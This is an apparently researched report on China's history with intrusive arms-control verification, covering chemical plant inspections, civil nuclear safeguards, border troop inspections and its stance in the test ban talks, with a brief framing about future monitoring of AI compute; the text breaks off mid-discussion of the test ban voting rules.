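# China and Intrusive Verification in Arms Control: The Record and What It Implies for Monitoring AI

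## What intrusive verification means and how China came to arms control

Verification in arms control means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement. Some of it can be done from outside the country, for instance by satellite. Intrusive verification gives foreign or international inspectors, instruments or auditors access to a state's territory, facilities, equipment or records. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and stayed out of most arms control until the 1980s. It now receives inspectors at chemical plants and civilian nuclear sites but keeps them away from its nuclear weapons. How China came to accept inspectors at some sites and not others matters for any new agreement that would need access to Chinese facilities, including proposed agreements to monitor the chips, data centers and training runs behind advanced artificial intelligence.

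### Degrees of intrusion

Verification measures differ in how far they reach into a country. From least to most intrusive, they run roughly like this:

1. Declarations. A state reports on its own activities, such as how much of a listed chemical its factories made last year. On their own, declarations are only as good as the state's honesty.

2. Remote sensing. Other states watch from outside with satellites, seismometers and similar equipment, which arms controllers call national technical means. The watched state need not consent, but only a few countries have good equipment of this kind.

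3. Permanent sensors on a state's soil. China hosts seismic, radionuclide and infrasound stations, which pick up ground tremors, radioactive particles and very low-pitched sound. They serve the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (the test ban treaty), which China has signed but not ratified and which is not in force. China's State Council Information Office, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), counted five stations certified since December 2016, in cities including Lanzhou, Guangzhou and Beijing, and one more at Kunming in August 2025.

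4. Routine inspection. Inspectors visit a site that the state has itself declared, on a schedule or by random selection.

5. Challenge inspection. Another state suspects a violation and asks for a visit, possibly to a site that appears in no declaration. The test ban treaty calls its version an on-site inspection.

6. Access to weapons themselves. Inspectors count missiles or warheads up close, or take radiation readings to confirm that an object is a real warhead. Such readings can give away the design.

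The order is not strict. A permanent camera inside a sensitive plant may reveal more than a one-day visit would.

Governments have two main ways of making the upper rungs tolerable. One is managed access, rules that let the inspected state shroud or withhold sensitive items while still showing whether it complies. If inspectors suspect that a drug factory is making nerve agent, the factory can drape a cloth over the control panel that shows its commercial recipe and let them take samples from the waste pipe. A cheat could hide evidence under the cloth, so the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host that withholds something to try to show by other means that it is complying.

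The other protection is a vote on whether the inspection goes ahead. Suppose a council of 40 states votes on a request for a challenge inspection, with 18 in favor, 12 against and 10 abstaining. Under a green light rule that requires 21 votes in favor, the inspection does not go ahead. Under a red light rule that requires 30 votes to stop it, it does. A government that mostly fears cheating will tend to want a red light rule, while one that mostly fears spies posing as inspectors will tend to want a green light rule. In the test ban talks, China pressed for tighter rules on starting an inspection because it was concerned about espionage, as Gallagher recounts in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019).

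Gallagher, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, also separates verification from transparency, and much of the friction between Washington and Beijing is over this distinction. Chinese specialists broadly agree that a treaty needs verification, but China may reject a voluntary transparency measure that it would accept as part of a binding treaty. American officials tend to find openness about the number and location of weapons reassuring in itself, and have often made it a condition for cooperation. Chinese officials care more about intentions, including whether the United States regards China as an adversary. They give weight to declaratory pledges, which are public promises about behavior that come with no inspection. The best known is the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Gallagher adds that Americans have long asked for transparency partly to gather intelligence,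 so Chinese suspicion of these requests has some basis. Her account relies on official statements and on experts who talk regularly with Americans, and she warns against taking either government's words at face value.

### From denunciation to membership

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. China was about fifteen months away from its own first test. Within a week of the treaty's conclusion, the Chinese government proposed a far more sweeping plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. The plan called for destroying all nuclear weapons, closing all foreign military bases, ending every kind of nuclear test, and setting up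 nuclear-free zones, including one covering the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. China also proposed a summit of all heads of government to discuss it.

The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued on the day of China's first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, called the Moscow treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It complained that three countries were protecting a nuclear monopoly. It did not object to intrusive verification, since the treaty provided for no inspections. China's own plan for total disarmament, at least as the ministry summarizes it, also included no means of checking compliance.

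Foreign governments mostly took the plan for propaganda. The US State Department used that word in August 1963 when it denied colluding with Moscow against China, according to NZPA-Reuter's report *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. Sinha, an official in India's foreign ministry, went further in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (1964), arguing that since 1958 China had backed nuclear-free zones to keep American weapons out of Asia while it built its own bomb. India was hardly neutral, having fought a border war with China in 1962, but Sinha could quote China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, telling Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons "are a mark of a first-class power".

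The monopoly charge also had substance. According to Gallagher, stopping China from getting the bomb was among the earliest aims of US-Soviet arms control. The Kennedy administration considered preventive military action. Mao Zedong had ordered the bomb program in 1955, during a confrontation over two offshore islands that Washington had pledged to defend with nuclear weapons. It seems quite possible that Beijing wanted the prestige and also sincerely believed the treaty was aimed at China.

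The distrust persisted, and in June 1966 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party newspaper, ruled out joining the test ban or any disarmament conference, according to an NZPA report headed *Limited Test Ban*. China also refused to sign the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and obliges all other members to forgo them. China would have been one of the five, but it objected that this division discriminated against developing countries.

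Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. After Beijing took the seat, it used the UN to insist that the superpowers disarm first. China's State Council Information Office (1995) lists such proposals at the UN special sessions on disarmament of 1978 and 1982. Gallagher writes that under the 1982 proposal, if the superpowers halved their arsenals and permanently stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, China would stop too and join later negotiations on reductions.

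By then China had started to take part. In 1980 it joined the Geneva disarmament conference, the main forum for negotiating such treaties. In 1984 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. As a member, China had to hand over information about nuclear exports that it had previously kept to itself. In 1985 it offered to open some of its civilian nuclear facilities to safeguards, and in 1988 it signed an agreement to do so. Scholars still disagree about how much of this change came from economic opening, American pressure or a real shift in outlook.

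The treaty dates below come from the annex in China Daily's *Full text of White Paper on Arms Control* (2005).

| Year | Step | Checking that came with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1980 | Joins the Geneva conference | None |
| 1984 | Joins the IAEA; accedes to the Biological Weapons Convention | Reports on nuclear exports; the biological convention has no inspectors |
| 1988 | Signs a safeguards agreement (in force 1989) | Routine inspection at civilian nuclear sites that China puts on a list |
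| 1992 | Accedes to the non-proliferation treaty | No compulsory inspections for the five recognized nuclear powers |
| 1993 | Signs the Chemical Weapons Convention (ratifies 1997) | Declarations, routine inspection and challenge inspection |
| 1996 | Signs the test ban treaty (not ratified) | Permanent sensors already; on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force |
| 1998 | Signs an additional protocol on safeguards (in force 2002) | Wider reporting to the IAEA |

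In *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (2022), Meier and Staack judge that China came late to arms control but had largely caught up by the mid-1990s. They also think it prefers binding agreements between governments, verified "with minimal invasiveness". The Chemical Weapons Convention fits that description poorly, because its challenge inspections are about as invasive as a worldwide treaty gets, and China was in the first group of countries to sign it. The description fits nuclear weapons better, since nothing in the table entitles an inspector to examine a Chinese warhead.

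### Who shapes the policy

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates and speaks for China on arms control. In 1997 it created a department solely for arms control and disarmament. The department's head, Zhang, presented the 2005 white paper to the press (*Speech at the Press Conference of the State Council Information Office*, 2005). Joining the Geneva conference had already brought more people into arms control work, because China needed more people who understood nuclear matters and could deal with foreign diplomats, scientists and officers.

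The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, the top military command, which commands the nuclear force. They also have a say in questions that are not strictly military. According to China's State Council Information Office, the committee that controlled arms exports in the 1990s brought together the foreign ministry, the General Staff of the armed forces and the commission that ran the defense industry, and major contracts went to the cabinet and the Central Military Commission for approval.

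Technical advice comes largely from the nuclear weapons laboratories, above all the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's warheads. During the Clinton administration, a lab-to-lab program brought Chinese and American scientists together for technical discussions and demonstration projects on arms control. The Chinese weapons scientists matter a good deal for verification because they know best what an inspector's instrument could reveal about a warhead.

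Outsiders cannot easily see how these bodies settle disagreements. Committee lists show who the members were, but that is weaker evidence of whose view prevailed than it seems.

### Verification in the white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025

China has issued three white papers (official policy statements) on arms control as a whole. None sets out a general doctrine of verification, so any account of China's principles has to draw on scattered remarks about particular treaties.

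In a 1995 document, China's State Council Information Office stressed the limits on arms control, which "must not impair the independence and sovereignty of any nation". It said states should adopt transparency measures voluntarily, as China had already argued in a 1991 UN working paper. But the document also proposed a convention under which all nuclear-weapon states would destroy their stocks "under effective international supervision". China thus accepted in principle that outsiders would one day supervise the destruction of its warheads, but only as part of universal nuclear abolition.

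The 2005 paper is the most favorable to inspectors. In *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2005), China's State Council Information Office praised the Chemical Weapons Convention for its "strict verification mechanism" and called it a successful example for other agreements. China had received 95 chemical inspections by then, and it asked for a fairer allocation of them. It also called on the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to make cuts "in a verifiable and irreversible manner". Every Chinese position still had to pass the test of sovereignty, and now also those of strategic stability and mutual trust.

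By November 2025, China's tone toward Washington had hardened. In its paper that month, China's State Council Information Office blamed the decay of arms control on "a certain country", a phrase that the Jamestown Foundation, in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, takes to mean the United States and does not find in the earlier papers. China's position on verification barely changed. The Office reported 701 chemical inspections by the end of 2024. It backed a biological weapons protocol with an "effective verification mechanism" and an internationally verifiable ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in warheads. As before, it called for verifiable cuts to the largest arsenals. On nuclear transparency, however, it held that each state should decide according to its own conditions and that "transparency in intentions and policies" matters most. This position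 allows China to continue not publishing how many warheads it has, where they are or how they are built, a practice specialists call warhead opacity.

*China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* (Mokry, 2026) finds the principles remarkably consistent across the three papers, and faults the newest for omitting any limits or verification measures for nuclear forces. That criticism is fair for China's own forces but too strong for the whole document, which proposes such measures for the largest arsenals and for fissile material producers. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025), which is based on the Chinese text, is less critical. Rust thinks full disclosure was never likely and might even have been a bad sign, because China could be giving up secrecy as part of a move away from a defensive posture. He also sees a possible opening for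 voluntary steps to reduce nuclear risks, now that China is more confident its arsenal would survive a first strike, though the white paper only faintly supports this.

China's conditions for joining nuclear reductions have become vaguer since 1982, when they included the superpowers halving their arsenals. The 2025 paper gives no figure and says that all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

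## Inspections China has accepted: chemical plants, civil nuclear sites and border troops

Most foreign inspectors who have worked in China went there under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends these inspectors. China has also opened a few civil nuclear sites to the IAEA, and each year it lets officers from Russia and Central Asia visit its troops near the shared borders.

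### Chemical plants

The convention sorts chemicals by the danger they pose. Schedule 1 lists warfare agents and their closest ingredients, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that a weapons program could readily use and that industry traditionally made in modest amounts. Schedule 3 lists bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War. The convention also covers a much larger group of ordinary organic chemical plants, because some of them could switch to making more dangerous chemicals.

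An inspection starts with a declaration, for which Chinese factories report their figures through an online system. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology manages the process, and a committee of seventeen government bodies coordinates it. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023), China's declaration for 2022 listed 1,450 plant sites. Of these, 1,390 were above the threshold for inspection, about 28% of all such sites worldwide.

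The OPCW, not China, then chooses which plants to inspect. It selects Schedule 2 plants for repeat visits according to risk. For Schedule 3 and ordinary plants, it uses a weighted random draw, which also spreads visits across countries. The convention gives the host at least 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 plant, where inspectors can normally stay for up to 96 hours. For the other, less dangerous kinds, the host gets at least 120 hours' notice and inspectors can normally stay for up to 24 hours.

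At the plant, staff brief the team and show it around. The inspectors compare production records and equipment with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They may also take samples, mainly at Schedule 2 plants. Before leaving, they review their preliminary findings with the hosts. Within ten days they write a final report, to which China can attach comments. If the report records an uncertainty or an issue needing further attention, the inspectors may return.

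China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to its State Council Information Office. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the total at more than 726 by July 2025. No other member has received as many.

These totals are small relative to the size of the industry. The foreign ministry counted 475 industrial inspections up to April 2023, so China received 33 more in the following 20 months, or about 20 a year. With 1,390 eligible sites, the average plant has roughly a one-in-seventy chance of being inspected in any year, though the chance is much higher for Schedule 2 plants. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year worldwide. China's own figures imply that it hosted at most about 30 of these a year in 2018 and 2019, an eighth of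 the total, though it had more than a quarter of the sites.

### What China wants changed

China has accepted the inspection system in principle. China's *Position Paper* (2008) called it "an important platform for confidence-building". In a position paper on industry verification, China (2023) again accepted the system but asked for a long list of changes, under the general rule that reform should not add to the burden on industry.

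Several of the requests are about paperwork. Inspectors often find mistakes in declared production capacity or in the codes for a plant's products, and China wants clearer instructions from the OPCW. It has done some of this work itself by compiling a catalogue of about 9,000 organic chemicals that any country can download. It attributes mismatches between countries' import and export figures to different ways of adding up trade data rather than to deliberate false reporting.

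Other requests would mean fewer visits to Chinese plants. For example, China wants the OPCW to reassess the risk from plants that handle a group of Schedule 2 chemicals used in flame retardants, and to inspect them less often. These plants now make up 60 to 70% of declared Schedule 2 facilities. Most are probably harmless, but the chemicals belong to this group because they contain a bond between phosphorus and carbon that is also found in nerve agents such as sarin, so fewer visits would provide somewhat less assurance.

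China is also worried about a coming "tipping point" in inspections of ordinary chemical plants. The draw favors plants that have never been inspected, and small countries are running out of them. The OPCW expects the number of countries with such plants to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years, which would concentrate inspections in the countries with the biggest industries. China proposes counting a plant as uninspected again once enough years have passed since its first inspection. That would put many small countries' plants back in the draw and shift some inspections away from China.

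Finally, China wants inspectors to have less "arbitrary discretion" when they evaluate results, and it wants member governments to approve any temporary measures by the OPCW's staff. All these requests look more like the lobbying one would expect from any country with a large chemical industry than like obstruction, and China was fairly accommodating in practice. During the pandemic, it opened five temporary points of entry and let inspectors work for two consecutive weeks across different provinces.

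### Old weapons and the military laboratory

The convention also requires members to declare past weapons programs. China declared former chemical weapons production facilities but no stockpile. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, only the United States, Russia, India and South Korea had declared stockpiles four years after the treaty took effect. Declarations are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how complete China's was. *China Chemical Overview*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes an allegation that a Chinese drug factory made a Schedule 1 chemical without declaring it. The foreign ministry maintains that every inspection has confirmed China's compliance, but routine inspections of declared activity are not designed to settle such an allegation.

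China lets inspectors into one military site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for research on protection against chemical weapons, and China keeps its single small-scale facility for this at the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Academy of Military Sciences. OPCW staff made a technical visit there in June 2019.

More than a quarter of all the inspections in China have covered chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there, and have had little to do with China's own conduct. Japanese forces buried or dumped large numbers of these weapons at the end of the Second World War, and the convention makes Japan responsible for destroying them. They have turned up at more than 120 locations. By March 2023 Japan had destroyed 65,903 of them with Chinese help, but it had missed four deadlines. The OPCW had inspected their storage and destruction 146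 times by April 2023. If the 2025 white paper divides inspections in the same way, the figure had reached 193 by the end of 2024, and these inspections accounted for more of the recent growth in the total than factory inspections did.

In a statement to the OPCW's governing council, China (2026) called for stronger monitoring to make sure that Japan meets its obligation on the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. China has a practical interest in this, because the weapons still injure people and each inspection keeps up the pressure on Japan.

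China supports the OPCW's routine work but has opposed letting its investigators assign blame. In June 2018, China and 23 other members voted against the decision that led the OPCW to set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China then voted against the organization's budget five years in a row because it paid for that work. China argues that the convention does not give the OPCW the power to assign blame.

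### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

A challenge inspection under the convention can take place anywhere on a member's territory, including military bases, and the member has no right to refuse it. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 states, vote within 12 hours to stop it. China and its friends on the council would struggle to find enough votes to block one.

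Managed access softens the obligation. The host can negotiate which rooms inspectors enter, and can wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them inside the site's perimeter.

During the negotiations, China feared that other states would use such inspections to spy on military sites unconnected with chemical weapons. It still joined the convention, though when it signed in January 1993 it attached a declaration warning against this kind of abuse.

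No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, of China or anyone else, even after chemical attacks in Syria. A government that requests one may have to reveal intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The Arms Control Association criticized the United States in 2001 for not using these inspections. China has accepted a legal duty to admit challenge inspectors, but since none have ever been sent, there is no evidence of how it would treat them.

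### Civil nuclear sites

China has accepted far less inspection in the nuclear field, mostly because it is required to accept less. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, as Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains. Inspectors in Germany check that nobody diverts material into bombs, but in China, which the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, they can only confirm that material at a particular site stayed in civilian use.

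The five recognized nuclear powers still voluntarily offered to accept inspections, partly to answer complaints that inspections burdened only the industries of countries without nuclear weapons. China was the last to do so, and its 1985 offer surprised the other delegates at the IAEA's annual conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The Soviet Union had just received its first such inspection. China did not name any sites when it made the offer, and the terms followed three years later in the IAEA's *Agreement of 20 September 1988 Between the People's Republic of China*.

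The IAEA picks sites to inspect from China's list. A facility usually gets onto the list when a foreign supplier asks for safeguards as a condition of a sale and the Chinese agency that oversees the defense industry approves. Law.asia's *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards* adds that suppliers seldom ask unless they are selling something sensitive. The safeguarded enrichment plant, which uses Russian centrifuges, fits this pattern.

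In 2019 China had three facilities under safeguards or holding safeguarded material, according to Hiroshima for Peace. These were one power reactor, one research reactor and one enrichment plant, when China had more than 40 power reactors running. France and Britain also had three facilities each, and Russia and the United States had one each. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in these countries, so there is no nuclear figure to compare with the 701 chemical inspections.

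China also has an additional protocol, an agreement that supplements basic safeguards. In early 2002 it became the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the legal steps for one, a fact its foreign ministry often mentions. In a country without nuclear weapons, such a protocol gives inspectors wider access, including to places with no declared nuclear material. China's much narrower version mainly requires reports on its nuclear dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons, and does not provide for the extra visits. It mainly helps the IAEA detect secret nuclear programs in other countries.

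China has also stopped publishing figures for its civil plutonium, the material that reprocessing plants separate from used reactor fuel. In 1997 it and eight other countries agreed to publish annual statements of their holdings. The arrangement is voluntary and involves no inspectors. China last reported holdings of about 41 kilograms, as of the end of 2016, and has published no statements since 2017.

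Forty-one kilograms of plutonium is a small amount for a nuclear power, though enough for several warheads. The lapse in reporting matters more because China was building larger reprocessing plants at the time, along with fast reactors that can produce plutonium well suited to weapons. American officials and outside experts worry that the civilian program could supply the military one. Stopping the statements broke no treaty and does not show that any plutonium has gone to weapons, but it removed the only regular public figure outsiders could have used to track the stock as it grew.

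### Border troops

The most intrusive military inspections China has accepted are probably also the least known. They grew out of talks with the Soviet Union that began in November 1989, after decades of hostility and a border war in 1969. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan continued the talks with China, negotiating together as one side called the Joint Party.

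The five states signed their first agreement in Shanghai in April 1996. Its text, in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996), covers a zone reaching 100 kilometers into each side's territory. Each December the two sides exchange figures on the troops and main weapons in the zone, which they must keep secret from everyone else. On the eastern part of the Russian-Chinese border, no exercise may involve more than 40,000 troops. Along the rest of the border, the limit is 4,000 troops or 50 tanks. If one side finds something suspicious, the other has seven days to explain it and may choose to invite a visit.

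A second agreement, signed in Moscow in April 1997, added ceilings and compulsory inspections. Jiang Zemin, then China's president, called it the Asia-Pacific's first treaty on reducing military forces, as RFE/RL (1997) reported. The treaty text in zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan* gives these limits for each side's forces in the zone, with border guards counted separately:

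| Category | Ceiling for each side |
| --- | --- |
| Army, air force and air defense aviation personnel | 130,400 |
| Tanks | 3,900 |
| Armored vehicles | 5,890 |
| Artillery systems | 4,540 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 |

The ceilings were not very demanding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Reduction of Military Forces in the Border Areas* put the planned Russian cut at 15% and noted that troops would stay where they were.

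The inspection rules are stricter. A side gives ten days' notice and names the declared units it wants to see, and the host can delay the visit only for reasons beyond its control. Hosts may cover sensitive equipment, and inspectors have no right to enter a space whose entrance is less than two meters wide, presumably because no tank would fit through it. If a side asks for an explanation and is unsatisfied, it can request what amounts to a small challenge inspection, covering an area of up to 16 square kilometers that is not on the list of declared units. Forces around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok are exempt, a concession to Russia, which has major cities and bases close to the border.

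The inspections still take place, with four rounds a year and eight visits in all, according to China Military Online's *China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan co-organize first round of border disarmament compliance* (2026). *中哈吉俄塔共同组织年度首轮边境裁军履约视察* (2026), by 杜 and 楚, two reporters for the Chinese military's newspaper, describes the first round of 2026. Nine inspectors led by a Russian lieutenant colonel crossed the border at Tongjiang and spent three days with a Chinese army patrol boat group. Their hosts briefed them on where the unit was based, how its barracks were laid out and how many people were present. The inspectors then looked through the equipment stores and signed a report. Nine Chinese inspectors crossed the other way and visited a Russian air defense missile brigade at Birobidzhan.

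The last round of the year, in September, was similar. The foreign team toured the offices, storerooms and grounds of a military subdistrict headquarters at Jixi, and the Chinese team inspected Russia's 338th missile and artillery brigade, according to *中哈吉俄塔五国完成本年度边境裁军履约视察* (2026), a report from the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik news agency. In both rounds China's inspectors saw a missile unit, while the visitors to China saw a less sensitive site. Two rounds are too few to establish a pattern, and the difference may only reflect which units each country keeps near the border.

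All public accounts of the results come from the participants, and all are favorable. In June 2025 the group that oversees the agreements found that troop levels were below the ceilings and inspections were on schedule, according to a Russian embassy statement reported in CentralasianLIGHT's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025). The figures are secret, so outsiders cannot check these accounts. Still, the arrangement has outlasted its original term, which ran to the end of 2020. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, praised the two agreements as "a successful example" in the foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary* (2026).

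### What the accepted inspections have in common

In every case, China has been treated no worse than comparable states. Reciprocity is the most visible common feature, but it is strict only on the border, where each visit entitles the other side to a return visit. Chemical inspectors visit American and Japanese factories under the same rules as Chinese factories, but China does not send them. The IAEA arrangement involves no exchange, though China knew that the other four nuclear powers had made similar offers first.

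Inspectors have also gone almost entirely to sites that China declared, although both the chemical convention and the 1997 border agreement provide for visits elsewhere. China has shown that it will agree to allow such visits when a treaty binds others equally and lets it cover sensitive items.

The small loss of secrecy seems to explain more. Military ownership alone does not keep inspectors out, since China accepted inspections of the chemical defense institute and the border units. But a patrol boat group has few secrets that would matter in a war with the United States, and the border agreement counts only missiles with ranges of up to 500 kilometers, which leaves out China's strategic nuclear forces. The end of China's plutonium statements would also support this explanation if China stopped them because the figures were becoming more sensitive, which is plausible but unproven.

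China also got something in return each time. The chemical inspections help it press Japan, safeguards let it buy foreign nuclear technology, and the border agreements reduced tension along a long and once dangerous border. Because China usually gave up little secrecy for these benefits, the cases cannot show how much it would give up for a larger one.

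## The test ban treaty: who may order an inspection, and why China has not ratified

An inspection under the test ban treaty could expose far more than a visit to a chemical plant would. Inspectors in China would most likely go to Lop Nur, the desert site in Xinjiang where China tested its nuclear weapons, and they would go only because another state suspected China of cheating.

Governments negotiated the treaty in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996. According to Zou Yunhua's report *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, China insisted in the later stages on protection against abuse of inspections and on the treaty taking effect only once every state able to test a nuclear weapon had joined. It accepted a compromise on inspections but largely got the conditions it wanted for the treaty to take effect, which is one reason nobody can yet order an inspection.

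China was still testing while it negotiated. In October 1993 it promised to help conclude a treaty "no later than 1996". The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) says China resisted an earlier finish because it wanted to carry out more tests. China announced its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day, according to a government statement that its chief negotiator, Sha Zukang, sent to the conference (Sha 1996, *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Head of the Delegation*). Sha has said more in public about China's thinking on the treaty than most Chinese officials.

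### The search of the Yinhe

In late July 1993, American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst, 2018) recounts that an American diplomat remembered the report as "solid gold intelligence". Tony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, insisted on a response.

American officials first tried quietly to persuade China to turn the *Yinhe* around. In early August, China made the dispute public, accused Washington of bullying and denied that the chemicals were aboard. American warships and aircraft tracked the ship until Saudi officials led a search of its 600 containers in the port of Dammam. The search found none of the chemicals. The State Department admitted this but did not apologize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. China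 demanded a public apology and compensation, and called the United States a "self-styled world cop", as the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported.

The intelligence may not have been entirely wrong. Some American officials maintained in private that the chemicals had been on the ship and that someone had unloaded or dumped them on the way. Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile program who had moved to Stanford, said sources in China had told him that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had stopped their export, according to the Stanford University News Service. If he was right, the Americans had out-of-date information, and China's export controls had worked. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, so neither is easy to check.

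One of those officials told the Los Angeles Times that he did not care whether the chemicals had been aboard, saying, "What counts is that people notice we're going to act". The United States had used secret information to force a search, had been wrong about the cargo, and had faced no penalty, which was close to what China feared from inspections in general.

In the test ban talks, Sha complained of "a self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'", which echoes China's language about the *Yinhe*. But China's fear of espionage predates that incident, since China had already raised it in the chemical weapons talks, which ended before the *Yinhe* sailed. The search of the ship probably gave China a good public argument for a position it already held.

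### What counts as evidence

The treaty provides for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations. Of these, 170 are seismic, 80 sample the air for radioactive material, 60 detect infrasound and 11 detect underwater sound. The network cannot always distinguish a very small nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a chemical blast, so negotiators also wanted inspectors to be able to visit suspicious sites. They disagreed about what evidence a government should need before requesting a visit.

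The United States wanted to allow inspection requests based on any kind of information, including what it learned from its own satellites and spies. It often pointed to Iraq, whose advanced nuclear program was discovered only in 1991 despite IAEA inspections. China wanted requests to rest on the treaty's own monitoring network. It called national technical means, such as a country's own satellites, "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", according to a history of the talks published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

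China was partly complaining about inequality, since few countries had good satellites. It proposed that the treaty organization have its own satellites, paid for internationally, and about 60 ground sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Only Pakistan supported the satellites, which most delegations thought far too expensive. The pulse sensors attracted more interest, but experts worried that lightning would set them off. Both proposals failed. China's willingness to propose them suggests that it objected less to satellites than to American control of them, although it could also have proposed an expensive system knowing that others would probably refuse to pay for it.

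In September 1995, China still said it would not accept an inspection triggered by national technical means or "any other information". By 6 June 1996, its position had softened considerably. Sha told the conference that national technical means might play a supplementary role if the data were technical, reliable, verifiable and lawfully obtained (United Nations 1996). He now focused on excluding "human intelligence", meaning reports from spies and informants. Russia had taken a similar position and also wanted to exclude intercepted communications.

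The talks' chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed a revised treaty text on 28 June. It allowed states to use national technical means in a way "consistent with generally recognised principles of international law", which delegates understood to exclude espionage. Sha had used very similar words three weeks earlier. The United States could accept the phrase because it allowed the use of satellites, but China wanted stronger assurances and was still objecting in August.

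The protection against espionage is weaker than it looks. A government can use a spy's tip to decide where to point a satellite, then base its inspection request on the photograph. The treaty mostly limits the evidence a government can present to the other members, not how it first becomes suspicious.

### How fast, and in how many steps

The United States suggested two phases of inspection, with more intrusive methods reserved for the second. China was initially open to this but proposed a much slower version. The suspicious state and the accused state would have to consult for up to three days. Considering the request and preparing the visit could then take up to three weeks. The first, less intrusive inspection would last no more than 15 days, and the second up to 30. Each inspection would need approval by two-thirds of the treaty's Executive Council, a committee of member states.

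The delay mattered because some of the evidence fades. Aftershocks from an underground explosion die away, and radioactive xenon gas may reach the surface only in small amounts. Inspectors look for a form of the gas called xenon-133, which loses half its radioactivity about every five days. After China's maximum delay of about 24 days, only about 4% of the original radioactivity would remain, compared with about 40% after a week, the limit in the final treaty.

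China's timetable would have weakened inspections without making them useless, because some evidence of a test lasts longer, including craters, underground cavities and radioactive argon. Pakistan also argued that a state could hide a test well enough to keep gas leaks and aftershocks negligible anyway.

Other countries also wanted inspections to be hard to order, and their positions reflected what they had to hide at least as much as their alliances. India, Pakistan and Israel held much the same position as China. Israel usually sided with the United States, but it feared that its neighbors would use the treaty to get inspectors into its nuclear facility at Dimona. It wanted ten days of compulsory consultation, longer than China wanted. Russia also wanted a two-thirds vote, but within seven days. The nuclear powers generally opposed the transparency measures that Australia and Canada suggested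 for former test sites.

### Thirty votes out of 51

Disagreement over the voting rule for inspections nearly prevented agreement on the treaty. Iran's draft of February 1996 proposed a "red light" rule for the first phase of an inspection, which would go ahead unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop it. On the 51-member council that negotiators eventually agreed on, that would mean 39 votes. China insisted on a "green light" rule, under which an inspection could go ahead only if the council voted to approve it.

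Ramaker's draft of 28 May was a compromise that used a green light, as China wanted, but required only a simple majority. The American delegation said it could "live with" this, but Sha said China could not. The draft reserved simple majorities for procedural questions, and he argued that sending inspectors into a country was plainly a question of substance, which required a two-thirds majority. When Ramaker kept the simple majority in his text of 28 June, Sha said China would be unable to sign.

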